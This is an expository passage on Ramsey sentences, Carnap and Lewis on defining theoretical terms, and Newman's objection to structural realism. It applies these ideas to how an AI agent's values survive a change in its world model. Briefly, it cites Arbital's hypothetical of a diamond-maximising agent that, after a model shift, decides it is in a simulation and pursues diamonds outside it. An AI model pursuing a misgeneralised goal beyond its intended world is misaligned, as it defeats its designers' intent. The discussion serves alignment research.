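# Ramsey sentences, Newman's objection and defining what an agent values by structural role

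## Structure, theoretical terms and values that depend on a world model

Some words get their meaning from a theory. A student of mechanics learns what "force" means by learning the laws in which the word occurs, and nobody could have taught her the meaning beforehand by pointing. On one influential account, such a word just means "whatever plays this part in the theory". The philosopher Frank Ramsey supplied the logical device behind this account in the 1920s, and a theory written in his form is called a Ramsey sentence. In 1928 the mathematician M. H. A. Newman published an objection to a related view. He argued that if the part is purely structural, almost any collection with the right number of things can play it.

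The dispute began in the philosophy of physics, but it also matters for anything that has goals. People care about forests, savings and their friends' happiness, and they know these things through a model of the world that they have built from what they see and hear and may have to revise. The same is true of an artificial agent that learns a model of its surroundings. If a valued thing is just whatever plays a certain role in the model, Newman's objection is a problem for values as well as for physical theories.

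### Observational and theoretical terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) describes two ways philosophers have distinguished theoretical terms from ordinary ones. The first depends on what the term refers to. "Electron", "neutrino" and "gene" are theoretical because they name things that nobody can directly observe, while "blue", "hard" and "colder than" name properties that people perceive. On the second, a term is theoretical if the axioms of a scientific theory determine its meaning. "Force" is theoretical in this sense because every method of measuring a force relies on some law of mechanics, such as Newton's second law or Hooke's law for springs.

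Philosophers disagree about where the observable ends. Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, took direct perception to exclude both instruments and inference, but he granted that plain seeing and elaborate measurement lie on a continuum, and that anyone who wants a line has to choose where to put it. Critics pointed out that a person wearing glasses is using an instrument, and that Newton applied colour words to particles of light that no one could see. Historians of science such as Thomas Kuhn and N. R. Hanson argued that even observation words depend on theories for their meaning. Ordinary words can also refer to something unobservable, as in "particle too small to see", an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) takes from Bas van Fraassen.

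The philosopher David Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, avoided most of this quarrel by making the distinction relative to a theory and a date. A theoretical term is one that the theory introduces and gives its meaning. Every other word in the theory is an old term, which people already understood before anyone proposed the theory, however they came to understand it. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, imagines a detective who explains a murder with a story about three conspirators, X, Y and Z. The three letters are the new terms. The old terms include "blood" and "clock", but also "because" and whatever mathematics the detective needs for the path of a bullet, which hardly refer to things one sees. Old terms are still called "observational", in the relaxed sense that they already have their meaning when the theory appears.

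### What a structure is

"Structural" has an exact sense in this debate, which Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, build up from sets. Start with a domain, which is any non-empty set of objects: say three people, Ann, Ben and Cal, in descending order of height. The relation "taller than" has an extension, the set of pairs of which it is true:

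{(Ann, Ben), (Ben, Cal), (Ann, Cal)}

The extension leaves out what the relation means. In W. V. Quine's example, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are true of exactly the same animals but mean different things.

Now take an atlas, a novel and a pamphlet, in descending order of price, and match Ann with the atlas, Ben with the novel and Cal with the pamphlet. Whenever one person is taller than another, the first person's book costs more than the second's, and the reverse holds too. A one-to-one matching with this property is an isomorphism. In symbols, if R is a relation on the first domain and S a relation on the second, a one-to-one matching f of the two whole domains is an isomorphism when, for all x and y,

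R(x, y) if and only if S(f(x), f(y)).

If there are several relations, the same matching has to work for all of them. The people, the books and three suitcases of different weights then all have the same structure. A structure is what remains of a domain and its relations when we ignore the differences between isomorphic cases.

Many relations lack this structure. Suppose Ann admires Ben, Ben admires Cal, Cal admires Ann, and nobody in the group admires anyone else. "Admires" also holds of exactly three pairs, but no matching turns it into "taller than", because nobody is taller than the tallest person, while everyone in the circle has an admirer. So a *given* relation's having one structure and lacking another is a real fact about it. It is a separate question whether we learn much from being told that *some relation or other* on a domain has a certain structure, and Newman's objection depends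 on this distinction.

### Russell on the unobserved world

In *The Analysis of Matter*, Bertrand Russell (1927) argued that we can know only the structure of the physical world beyond our experience. He used the same definition of structure, by which an accurate map shares the structure of the region it maps and a gramophone record shares the structure of the music. He concluded that when we reason from our perceptions to their causes, "it is only structure that we can validly infer".

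Russell's argument starts from a causal account of perception. When someone hears a tune, her experience is the end of a causal chain that began outside her body. She knows the experience directly, including its quality, but has to infer everything further back. Russell's main rule for such inferences was that different effects have different causes. If a red patch and a green patch look different, the light from them differs too. If notes form a series from low to high, the stimuli also form a series, ordered by some property that corresponds to pitch. The listener cannot work out what that property is like in itself. Russell thought physics is so mathematical because perception supports only mathematical conclusions about the physical world. He decided that even knowledge of time is inferred, from present memories and fading sensations, although people assume that the time between their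 experiences is the same as the time of physics.

Russell's rule that different experiences have different causes does not hold in reverse. A man half a mile away looks the same whether or not he frowns, and Russell conceded that several causes often match a single experience. Frigg and Votsis point out that the rule therefore cannot establish an isomorphism by itself. Russell must also assume that the relations among experiences mirror the relations among their causes. This gap is fairly modest, and Newman's objection does not depend on it. Newman, whom Russell thanks in his preface along with Ramsey, argued that purely structural knowledge has little value even if people have it.

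The view attracted Russell partly because the alternatives looked worse. He thought the common-sense belief that perception reveals objects as they are was self-contradictory. He thought strict deduction could not refute solipsism, the view that one can infer nothing beyond one's own experience, but all of science relies on induction and causality, and he was prepared to rely on them too. Phenomenalism accepts other people's experiences but nothing unexperienced. He considered this an unstable compromise, because trusting another person's testimony already involves reasoning from an effect to its cause. The view also appealed to him because, if physics leaves the inner character of matter open, nothing in physics prevents experiences from being among the events that make up a brain, which narrows the gap between mind and matter.

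John Worrall argued in 1989 that structure survives scientific revolutions even when the objects a theory posits do not. Augustin Fresnel's theory of light described waves in a solid ether. James Clerk Maxwell's theory replaced the ether with an electromagnetic field, but Worrall observed a continuity of form between the two theories.

Russell did notice one problem concerning value. He wrote that nobody can conclude from a picture's looking beautiful that there is beauty in the light coming from it, since beauty may depend on qualities that a structural description leaves out. If beauty depended only on structure, a musical score would be as beautiful as the music.

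### Values inside a predictive model

An agent with goals meets Russell's predicament in a practical form, because it receives observations and has to act on a world that lies behind them. One standard way to describe its beliefs is a predictive model, which is a probability distribution over observations. Such models usually work through latent variables, quantities that the agent does not observe but that help to generate what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the example of a die of unknown bias, where the rolls are the observations and the bias is latent. A coin makes the arithmetic easier. If λ is the coin's unknown chance of landing heads, the model assigns to a series of tosses x₁, …, xₙ the probability

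P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(λ) P(x₁ | λ) ⋯ P(xₙ | λ) dλ.

The overall probability of the tosses is the average of their probabilities under each possible bias, weighted by how plausible each bias was at the start.

A model can make these predictions without containing λ. If every bias is equally plausible at the start, a rule that only keeps a tally of heads and tosses gives the same probabilities. After h heads in n tosses, it assigns heads on the next toss a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). Two agents could therefore bet identically on every toss even though only one of them has a variable for the coin's bias.

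That would be harmless if agents cared only about their observations. Most human values do not look like that. As Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, observes, a person can want strangers whom she will never meet to be happy, which is different from wanting evidence that they are. Her utility function, the rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is, takes latent variables as its input. Given observations x, she prefers the action a with the highest expected utility,

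EU(a) = Σ P(λ | x, a) U(λ),

where λ now stands for any latent variable and the sum runs over its possible values. A property or latent variable on which an agent's utility depends is a valued concept.

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives a simple example of what can then happen. Programmers want an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. They know about atoms but not about nuclei, and they count as diamond any carbon atom bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent's model represents each atom as a token with a number for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the tokens of type 6 whose lists contain exactly four other tokens of type 6.

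Then the agent learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no tokens of type 6, so the utility function has nothing to identify as diamond, even though diamonds still exist. Forbidding the agent to change its basic vocabulary would not help. Arbital describes an agent that can only consider worlds made of classical atoms. After seeing the results of quantum experiments, it would come to believe that an enormous computer, itself built of classical atoms, was simulating those results, and it would try to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation.

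The remedy seems obvious to a chemist, who would define carbon by its role in the old model and look for whatever plays the same role in the new one. In the old model, carbon formed four bonds, burned in oxygen and crystallised into something very hard. In the new model, nuclei with six protons do all this together with their electrons, and the sharing of electrons plays the role of bonding, so the chemist counts these as carbon. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding but gives no general formula for it, although *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) had proposed a translation that depends only on the structure of the two models. This approach appeals for much the same reason as Worrall's, since the pattern of relations between a theory's objects may survive even when the objects drop out. A utility function defined on camera images would need no translation,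 but it would assign pictures of diamonds the same value as diamonds.

### Three questions about a role

Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. Lewis concludes in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* that the word names nothing, because nothing comes close to filling the role the theory gave it. An agent that valued phlogiston, or the happiness of ghosts (the example in *The Pointers Problem*), would have a utility function that depends on something that doesn't exist. Lewis was inclined to let a term name whatever comes nearest to filling its role, provided it comes near enough. On this view, "atom" can name carbon atoms even though they aren't quite what the classical atomists supposed.

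Lewis thought scientists could reasonably hope that only one thing fills a theoretical term's role. If two things fill it, he held, the term names neither. His hope depended on having many old words with fixed meanings, and he wrote that he would not be surprised if someone who allowed only an observation language had trouble with multiple occupants. A purely structural definition is more restricted still, because the only old words it can use are those of logic and mathematics, and Newman's objection applies to definitions of this kind.

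A role with many fillers can be harmless to an agent in one situation and ruinous in another, depending on whether the fillers lead to different choices among the options it actually has. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon-12 but has two extra neutrons, so the old word "carbon" could come to mean "nucleus with six protons" or "nucleus with six protons and six neutrons". Suppose the agent can build either a diamond of ten million carbon-12 atoms or a diamond of twelve million carbon-14 atoms. If any nucleus with six protons counts, it builds the larger diamond, and if only carbon-12 counts, it builds the smaller one. But if it has only carbon-12 to work with, both definitions rank all its options the same way.

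## How a Ramsey sentence defines a term by its role

Whether a role has one filler, several or none depends on exactly what the role is, and chemists rarely write out everything they believe about carbon. Ramsey's method gives "role" an exact meaning by turning a theory into a single sentence that removes the theoretical terms but keeps their pattern of connections.

### Building the sentence

Consider a small theory of colour, adapted from one in *Ramsey equivalence* (2017). Its observational terms are "red" and "blue". Its theoretical terms are "scarlatineal" and "azurean", which describe things that contain one or the other of two imaginary kinds of particle. It has three axioms:

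1. Everything red is scarlatineal.
2. Everything blue is azurean.
3. Nothing is both scarlatineal and azurean.

Nobody can see the particles, and people know the two new words only from these axioms. The theory still predicts that no visible thing is both red and blue.

To build the Ramsey sentence, start by joining the axioms with "and". With R, B, S and A for the four terms, this gives

∀x(Rx → Sx) ∧ ∀x(Bx → Ax) ∧ ∀x¬(Sx ∧ Ax),

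where ∀x means "for every x", → means "if … then", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Next, put a variable in place of each theoretical term wherever it occurs, X for S and Y for A. The result is neither true nor false, because X and Y don't stand for anything yet. Finally, put "there are properties X and Y such that" in front:

∃X∃Y [∀x(Rx → Xx) ∧ ∀x(Bx → Yx) ∧ ∀x¬(Xx ∧ Yx)].

In English: there are two properties such that everything red has the one, everything blue has the other, and nothing has both. The same steps work for any theory with a finite list of axioms, and the general form is

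∃X₁…∃Xₙ TC(o, X₁, …, Xₙ).

Here o is the list of observational terms. T stands for the axioms that contain only theoretical terms, such as axiom 3, and C for the axioms that connect theoretical terms with observational ones, such as axioms 1 and 2. A realiser of the theory is any set of properties or relations that makes TC true when assigned to the variables.

On the standard reading, the variables X and Y can each take any collection of things as a value, however little its members have in common. Suppose the world contains only a tomato, a bluebell and a green leaf. The tomato has to be in X and the bluebell in Y, but the leaf can be in X, in Y or in neither. So the theory has three realisers, and nothing in the axioms favours any one of them.

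The original version in *Ramsey equivalence* is stricter. Under its axioms, the scarlatineal things are exactly the red things and the azurean things are exactly the blue ones. The theory therefore has only one realiser, and replacing its theoretical terms with variables loses nothing. But the new words are then little more than synonyms for "red" and "blue". Serious theories are seldom like this. Two different particle collisions, for example, can set off the same pattern of detectors, so the observable facts don't determine which one occurred.

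### Once upon a time

Ramsey's example in *Theories* (1929) concerns a man who sees red or blue, feels his eyes open and shut, and takes steps forward and backward. To explain these experiences, Ramsey supposes that the man is walking round a circle of three places. The first place is always blue, the second alternates between blue and red, and the third changes colour according to no known law. A "dictionary" connects the theory with the experiences. For instance, the man sees blue when he is at a blue place with his eyes open. Ramsey concluded that the best way to write such a theory is to put the axioms and the dictionary behind a single prefix, ∃α, β, γ. The three variables replace the theoretical terms for where the man is, which places are blue and whether his eyes are open.

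He also considered defining each theoretical term outright in terms of experience. For a finite system this is always possible, but the definitions are complicated and partly arbitrary. For example, one could define the third place as red except when the man sees that it is blue. If the man later discovered that the place goes through a regular cycle of colours, the new law would be false under the old definition, because the definition makes the place red whenever he isn't looking. He would have to change what his words mean to add what he had learned. With the prefix, he can add the law to the axioms.

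Whatever he adds has to go inside the prefix, though. Ramsey compared the claims of a theory to sentences in a story that begins "Once upon a time". If the story opens with a king and continues "He had three daughters", the second sentence has no complete meaning by itself, since it continues a claim about *some* king. The same goes for "the leaf is scarlatineal". Both of these are true in the world of the tomato, the bluebell and the leaf:

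∃X∃Y [TC(R, B, X, Y) ∧ X(leaf)]

∃X∃Y [TC(R, B, X, Y) ∧ ¬X(leaf)]

Separate Ramsey sentences for "the leaf is scarlatineal" and "the leaf is not scarlatineal" can both be true, because different realisers can make them true. They therefore can't be translations of the two claims, which contradict each other. Putting both claims under a single existential prefix preserves the contradiction. Ramsey remarked that people can reason perfectly well about the characters in a story, provided they don't take half of what they say to be about a different story.

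On this view, an added claim means whatever difference it makes to what the whole theory implies about observations. If nobody has looked at the leaf, calling it scarlatineal implies that it isn't blue. Once everyone knows that the leaf is green, the claim adds nothing. Ramsey applied the same reasoning to the question of whether there is a planet the size and shape of a teapot. The question has meaning as long as an experiment might decide it. If people learn that no experiment could, it loses that meaning unless they restore it with a new axiom, such as one about which orbits a planet can have.

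This account fits awkwardly with how scientists reason. They routinely draw conclusions from individual theoretical sentences, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey gave no translation of such sentences that both fits his view of their meaning and obeys ordinary logic.

### The same predictions from a weaker claim

A theory and its Ramsey sentence have exactly the same observational consequences. Half of the proof is immediate, because if the scarlatineal and azurean things fit the axioms, then some properties fit the axioms. So the theory implies its Ramsey sentence and everything that follows from it.

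For the other half, let φ be any sentence that follows from the theory and contains no theoretical terms, and suppose that the Ramsey sentence is true. Then some properties X and Y realise the theory. If we reinterpret "scarlatineal" and "azurean" to name X and Y, the axioms are true, and so is φ. But φ contains neither word, so reinterpreting them can't have changed whether it is true. Hence φ is true whenever the Ramsey sentence is.

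The proof also works when φ is about unobservable objects. In *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, Ketland uses separate variables for observable and unobservable objects, and shows that the two versions of a theory agree even on sentences about how many unobservable objects there are. A Ramsey sentence removes the names of theoretical properties and relations, but anyone who accepts it is still committed to whatever objects the theory requires.

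The Ramsey sentence is still a weaker claim than the theory. Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (2)* (2022) compares the theory to the sentence "I have one million euros", which can be false even if somebody has a million euros. Suppose a chemist isolates both kinds of particle and finds that bluebells contain both. Axiom 3 is then false, and so is the theory. The Ramsey sentence is still true as long as nothing is both red and blue, because being red and being blue can themselves serve as X and Y. In fact, this Ramsey sentence is true exactly when nothing is both red and blue.

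The example assumes that "scarlatineal" has a meaning apart from the theory, so that the chemist can discover that the theory is wrong about scarlatineal things. Someone who thinks the word gets its meaning only from the theory will ask what the chemist could have found. Carnap held a similar view and wanted to know which part of a theory supplies the meaning.

### Carnap's split and the epsilon operator

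Carnap presented Ramsey's device as his own idea at a conference in 1955. He later saw Ramsey cited in a paper by Carl Hempel, looked up the passage in his own copy of Ramsey's book and found it "neatly underlined by myself". *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'* (Psillos 2000), which introduces a lecture Carnap gave in 1959, quotes the letter that tells this story. Carnap's new contribution was to apply the device to a problem Hempel had raised. Hempel had argued that the axioms of a theory both give terms such as "electromagnetic field" their meaning and make claims about the world, and he doubted that anyone could separate these two functions.

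Simply declaring the axioms true by definition won't do. As Schwarz, in *Implicit Definitions, Part 2*, observes, no stipulation can make phlogiston theory true. Carnap stipulated something weaker, a conditional that philosophers now call the Carnap sentence:

∃X₁…∃Xₙ TC(o, X₁, …, Xₙ) → TC(o, t₁, …, tₙ),

where t₁, …, tₙ are the theoretical terms. In other words, if anything realises the theory, then the things that the theoretical terms stand for do. The Ramsey sentence and the Carnap sentence together are logically equivalent to the original theory. The Ramsey sentence carries all the observational content. To show that the Carnap sentence carries none, Carnap applied Ramsey's method to it, replacing its theoretical terms with variables and putting a prefix in front of the whole conditional. The result is a truth of logic. If the theory has a realiser, that realiser makes the conditional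 true, and if it has none, the "if" clause is false and any values will do.

This division depends on treating the Carnap sentence as true by virtue of meaning. Anyone who thinks theoretical terms have meanings of their own can reject that assumption. In the bluebells case, the Ramsey sentence is true and the theory is false, so the Carnap sentence is false.

In the 1959 lecture Carnap went on to give explicit definitions. Part of his motive was practical. To report yesterday's temperature in Santa Barbara in Ramsey's style, one would have to write out all of the relevant physics behind perhaps twenty quantifiers, because "there is a quantity whose value was so many degrees" could be about anything. He wanted a short word for temperature that he could still define in the old vocabulary together with logic. For this he borrowed a device from the mathematician David Hilbert. The expression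 εx Fx stands for some thing that is F, if there is one, without specifying which. Its only axiom is

∃x Fx → F(εx Fx).

Write u for a whole list of values X₁, …, Xₙ, and t for the list of theoretical terms. Carnap's definition is

t = εu TC(o, u),

and each single term then names the corresponding member of the list. If we let F in Hilbert's axiom be "realises the theory", the axiom becomes

∃u TC(o, u) → TC(o, εu TC(o, u)).

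The definition equates t with the epsilon expression, so substituting t for that expression gives the Carnap sentence. On these definitions, the Carnap sentence is therefore true by virtue of meaning.

The epsilon operator leaves the choice between realisers arbitrary. Carnap illustrated this with a number a, defined as εn(n = 1 or n = 2 or n = 3). It is one of the three numbers, but no fact or proof can settle whether it is 1. Similarly, "scarlatineal" would be true either of the tomato alone or of the tomato and the leaf, and nothing would settle which. Carnap was happy with this because a physicist may later want to narrow a term's meaning by adding axioms, and a definition that had already picked out one thing would get in the way. Ramsey avoided definitions altogether for a similar reason.

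Gogianu, in *Carnap Sentences and the Newman Problem*, is less satisfied, and gives the example of someone who describes "the neighbour across the hall" without knowing that the neighbour has an identical twin. The epsilon operator does no better than that description. This may be good enough for a physicist who is still looking for laws, but it is less adequate for an agent that has to act today on a preference for scarlatineal things, which can't tell from the definition whether to save the leaf.

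### Lewis's definitions

Lewis's 1970 method starts from the same list of variables but adds a demand for uniqueness. A theoretical term names the corresponding member of the one and only realiser. For the colour theory, the definition of the first term is

S = ιX ∃Y ∀U∀V [TC(R, B, U, V) ↔ (U = X ∧ V = Y)],

where ιX means "the X such that" and ↔ means "if and only if". So S is the X that, together with some Y, makes up the only pair that fits the axioms.

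Defining the terms all at once avoids circularity. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, explain this with the belief that it is raining. The belief makes people take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry, so describing its role requires mentioning a desire, and describing the desire's role requires mentioning beliefs. Lewis replaces the words for both states with variables and describes the whole pattern in language that people already understand, so neither definition depends on the other.

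Lewis held that the terms of an unrealised theory, such as "phlogiston", name nothing. This goes beyond Carnap's conditional, which leaves open that they name something, though no one could ever find out what. Lewis needed a logic that allows empty names, and in the one he chose, any identity between two empty names is true, which has the odd result that phlogiston is ectoplasm. David Balcarras (2026), in *Defining theoretical terms*, finds this implausible and moves the account to a weaker logic, while defending the requirement of a unique realiser.

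In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis explains how a slightly wrong theory can still define its terms. His method is to find a weaker theory that follows from the original and is realised by exactly the things that nearly realise the original, and to treat this weaker theory as the one that introduced the terms. For example, the weaker theory could be the classical theory of atoms without the claim that atoms can't be split. There must still be only one near-realiser, and Lewis gives no measure of how close it must come.

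Lewis and Carnap's real disagreement is over theories with several realisers. Lewis saw only two ways to keep Carnap's conditional in this case. Either the terms name nothing although the theory is true, or they name the members of an arbitrarily chosen realiser. Both options seemed to him to treat a theory as a device for calculating, and neither matched people's impression that they understand the terms of a true theory without having made any such choice. He therefore held that the terms of a theory with several realisers name nothing, and he counted the theory as false. By this standard, the colour theory is false in the world of the tomato, the bluebell and the leaf, even though its Ramsey sentence is true and all its predictions are correct.

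To reach this verdict, Lewis had to accept that his definitions make the theory equivalent to the claim that it has *exactly one* realiser, which is stronger than the Ramsey sentence and doesn't follow from the axioms. He argued that a scientist who proposes a theory in order to introduce new terms also implicitly asserts their definitions. He suggested testing this by asking whether people would call a theory true or false if they came to think it had two realisers. Calling it false would support Lewis, and calling it true would support Carnap. If people couldn't decide, which seems quite likely, the two accounts would be rival proposals for making the language more precise.

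The method has a considerable advantage when the role has a unique realiser, because we can then deduce what the term refers to. Suppose that physiologists posit a hormone, described only as the substance that a certain gland secretes and that controls a certain reaction. Later, biochemists find that a substance with a known formula fits this description and that the gland secretes nothing else. It follows that the hormone *is* that substance. Butterfield and Gomes stress that this identity is the conclusion of an argument, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept it. If an agent's old concept of carbon were defined this way, the agent could work out from its new physics what carbon is, without any further decision about values. It would have to know that nothing else fits the definition, which is the more demanding premise.

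An agent would also have to settle what to value when its own actions can change what fills the role. On Lewis's account, a theoretical term names, in each possible world, whatever uniquely realises the theory there, much as "the number of planets" could have named a different number. Suppose a drug made the gland secrete a different substance that filled the same role. Someone who values whatever fills the role would have no reason to object to the drug, but someone who values the original substance would have lost something.

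It is also unclear which claims belong to the definition. Physicists have revised their beliefs about electrons many times. Lewis considered defining "electron" by the latest theory, but then its meaning keeps shifting without anyone noticing. He also considered defining it by the original theory, but then historians of physics know more about its meaning than physicists do. He left the matter open. Papineau (1996) accepts that no clear line separates the claims that define a term from the rest, but argues that this is usually harmless because it is normally still determinate what the term refers to.

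### What the old terms contribute

Lewis's demand for uniqueness would be hopeless if the old vocabulary were thin, and two features of his method keep it rich.

One is that Lewis writes every theoretical term as a name. He would replace "the tomato is scarlatineal" with "the tomato has scarlatineality", and he counts "has" as an old term with a fixed meaning. His variables therefore range over entities of any kind, including substances, states and properties. The tomato and the leaf form a collection, but they supply a rival candidate for scarlatineality only if they share a property that the bluebell lacks. The 1970 paper does not exclude such a property, but Lewis later proposed preferring natural properties.

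The other is that old terms keep their meaning when they apply to things nobody can observe. Lewis's old vocabulary includes phrases such as "it is a law that" and what he calls mixed terms, such as "bigger than", which holds between bricks and between molecules. John Winnie had proved in 1967 that a scientific theory can't have only one realiser. Lewis accepted the proof but denied that it applied to his view, because Winnie let the extension of "bigger than" vary among unobservable things as long as it stayed the same among observable ones. One can then swap the roles of a large molecule and a small one and adjust "bigger than" so that the theory is still true. If "bigger than" keeps its ordinary meaning for molecules, the swap makes the theory false.

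The number of realisers a theory has depends heavily on which words its interpreters hold fixed. Ketland uses variables to replace both the purely theoretical relations and the relations between observable and unobservable objects. His Ramsey sentences allow many realisers that Lewis would rule out.

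## Newman's objection and what it proves

Under Russell's theory, people can describe the unobserved world only in the terms of logic and mathematics. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, argued that anyone who has only such a description knows almost nothing about that world except how many things it contains.

### The argument in five steps

Newman did not object to Russell's belief in unobserved things, and he found the emphasis on structure attractive. He illustrated it with the London Underground, which can be described with a plan of each station and a map that shows every station as a single dot. He suggested that "matter consists of atoms" similarly means that matter divides into groups, and that describing each group and then their arrangement gives a good idea of the whole. Newman thought that only evidence could settle whether matter has this purely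 structural property, and that the evidence favoured atoms, but he objected that on Russell's theory nobody would need the evidence.

His argument runs as follows:

1. People know only the structure of the unobserved world.
2. Everything they know about it therefore has the form "there is a relation R such that the unobserved things, with respect to R, have structure W".
3. A relation is any set of pairs (or triples, and so on), whether or not the pairs have anything in common.
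4. For any collection of things, every set of pairs of its members exists.
5. If the collection has the right number of members, at least one of these sets gives it structure W.

So the statement in step 2 is true of any collection of the right size, and anyone who knows the size can deduce that the statement is true without further observation.

Step 1 is Russell's doctrine, and step 3 is his own definition of a relation. Most of the information is lost at step 2. Ketland's *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II* (2009) gives an example. The physicist Max Born was the grandfather of the singer Olivia Newton-John. If we replace "grandfather" with a variable, we are left with only the claim that Born bears some relation or other to Newton-John, which would be just as true of Born and anybody else.

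Russell could try to avoid step 2 by saying which relation he means. Newman thought he meant causal continuity, so that neighbouring points on a map of the world's structure stand for causally continuous events. But if people know only structure, they know nothing about causal continuity except that it has structure W. "Causal continuity" is then just a label for whichever relation has that structure, and the statement is as empty as before.

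### Carrying a relation across

Step 5 needs a proof, and a small case contains the whole idea. Take four people in descending order of height, Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee, and four things with little in common: a teaspoon, a comet, the city of Lima and a toothache. Match Ann with the teaspoon, Ben with the comet, Cal with Lima and Dee with the toothache. "Taller than" holds of six pairs of people. Replace each person in those pairs with the thing matched to them:

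{(teaspoon, comet), (teaspoon, Lima), (teaspoon, toothache), (comet, Lima), (comet, toothache), (Lima, toothache)}

By steps 3 and 4 this set is a relation on the four things, and it ranks them exactly as height ranks the people.

For the general case, let R be a relation on a domain U, and let f be a one-to-one matching of U with another domain V. Define a relation S on V by

S = {(f(x), f(y)) : R(x, y)}.

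If R(x, y), then S(f(x), f(y)) by definition. Conversely, suppose S(f(x), f(y)). Then some pair (u, v) in R has f(u) = f(x) and f(v) = f(y). Since f never matches two things with the same thing, u is x and v is y, so R(x, y). This is the condition for an isomorphism. The proof assumes nothing about V except that it has as many members as U. If there are several relations, we carry each across the same matching. As Ketland notes, V can also be larger than U. Part of V then has the required structure, and the leftover members stand in none of the relations.

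Counting the relations on the four things shows how much information is lost. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs, including the pair of each thing with itself. A relation either contains or omits each pair, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 relations. Of these, 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 are strict linear orders, which rank the things from first to last without ties. Suppose someone who doesn't know what "older than" means learns that it is a strict linear order on the four things. She can then rule out all but 24 of its 65,536 possible extensions. If she learns only that *some* relation is a strict linear order on the four things, she can't rule out any of them.

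The same holds for every other pattern. The 65,536 relations fall into 3,044 different structures, and for any four things, each of those structures is given by some relation among them. If one physicist says that some relation gives the four things a certain structure, and another says that some relation gives them a different one, both are right.

A purely structural claim does constrain how many things there are. "Some relation ranks these things with no last member" is false of our four things, and of any other finite collection, but true of every infinite one. Ketland similarly observes that claiming only that the world has the structure of Minkowski spacetime, the geometry of special relativity, amounts to claiming that it contains at least as many things as there are real numbers.

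### Real and important relations

Newman thought the only possible defence against his objection was to deny that every set of pairs is a relation in the relevant sense. He imagined four events, a, α, β and γ, and a relation that holds only from a to each of the others. We can define it by the formula "x is a, and y is α or β or γ". He called such a relation fictitious, because its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. Perhaps the world's structure comes from a real relation, which has some further property.

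His answer was that real relations are too easy to find. Someone who knows even one structure of the events has a map of them, and can name each event after its point on the map. Relations between the names then give new relations between the events. In the example, one event is named with a Latin letter and the other three with Greek letters, so "has a name from a different alphabet" links exactly the right events. This relation is silly, but it is more than a bare list. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, point out that the method is general. The teaspoon bears our constructed relation to the comet because the teaspoon's match is taller than the comet's match, and we can describe any relation that we carry across a matching in a similar way.

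This defeats the requirement that a relation be more than a list, but a stricter requirement might still work. Newman considered and rejected a distinction between important and trivial relations. We would have to compare the importance of relations while knowing only which things they hold between, and he thought it absurd to make importance a basic, unanalysable feature of the world. His better argument was that even if there were a class of important relations, Russell would need evidence that some structures don't come from any relation in that class. If the important relations are varied enough to produce every structure, restricting attention to them doesn't help.

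Newman concluded that people must directly understand at least one relation among unobserved events. He suggested "causal proximity", which holds when two events happen near each other or overlap. Learning the structure of that particular relation would tell people something about the world. But Russell's theory would then lose much of its appeal. People first encounter proximity among their own experiences, and they would have to derive from it a concept general enough to apply to the constituents of atoms. And if they can understand one thing about the unobserved world that isn't structural, Russell has to explain why they can't understand others.

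In an April 1928 letter to Newman, which Demopoulos and Friedman quote at length, Russell agreed that his claim to know nothing but structure was "either false or trivial" and said he was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed this himself. He said he had always assumed that an experience and an unexperienced event can overlap in space and time, and that people perceive this relation among their experiences. That is very close to Newman's amended theory. He also remarked that a claim about number is not quite so trivial if the number is finite. Gregory Landini argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (2018) that a crucial "not" is missing from the printed letter, which would change our understanding of how Russell saw the challenge but would not affect the mathematics.

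Newman's article, his only one in philosophy, attracted little attention for decades. *An Addendum to Demopoulos and Friedman (1985)* (1989) describes one exception. In 1940 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite used Newman's argument against the physicist Arthur Eddington, who replied without understanding how general the argument was.

### Adding observational terms

Most Ramsey sentences contain observational terms, so Newman's theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Demopoulos and Friedman (1985) extended the objection to this case in *Bertrand Russell's The Analysis of Matter*. They argued that if a theory is consistent, all its purely observational consequences are true, and the world contains the right number of things, then the truth of its Ramsey sentence is a theorem of mathematics. They concluded that Ramsey's method "trivializes physics", because a physicist who asserts only the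 Ramsey sentence makes no substantive claim about anything unobservable.

A new version of the colour theory shows how this works. This time the particles appear as objects in their own right, of two kinds, S-particles and A-particles:

1. Everything red contains an S-particle.
2. Everything blue contains an A-particle.
3. Nothing contains particles of both kinds.

Ketland would replace "contains" with a variable too, since it connects observable things with unobservable ones. The Ramsey sentence is then

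∃Z∃X∃Y [every red thing bears Z to an X, every blue thing bears Z to a Y, and nothing bears Z both to an X and to a Y],

where X and Y stand for kinds of unobservable object and Z for a relation between observable and unobservable objects.

Suppose the observable world consists of the tomato, the bluebell and the green leaf, and the only unobservable objects are two neutrinos in a distant galaxy. Let Z pair the tomato with one neutrino and the bluebell with the other. Let X be true only of the tomato's neutrino and Y only of the bluebell's. The Ramsey sentence is then true, even though neither neutrino has ever been near the tomato or the bluebell. If there were only one neutrino, the sentence would be false, because both X and Y would have to be true of it, and the tomato would then bear Z to something of both kinds.

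In 2004 Ketland turned this pattern into a theorem. A model of a theory is a structure in which the theory is true, and a full model is one whose relation variables range over every relation on its domain. His theorem states that a Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a full model that meets two conditions:

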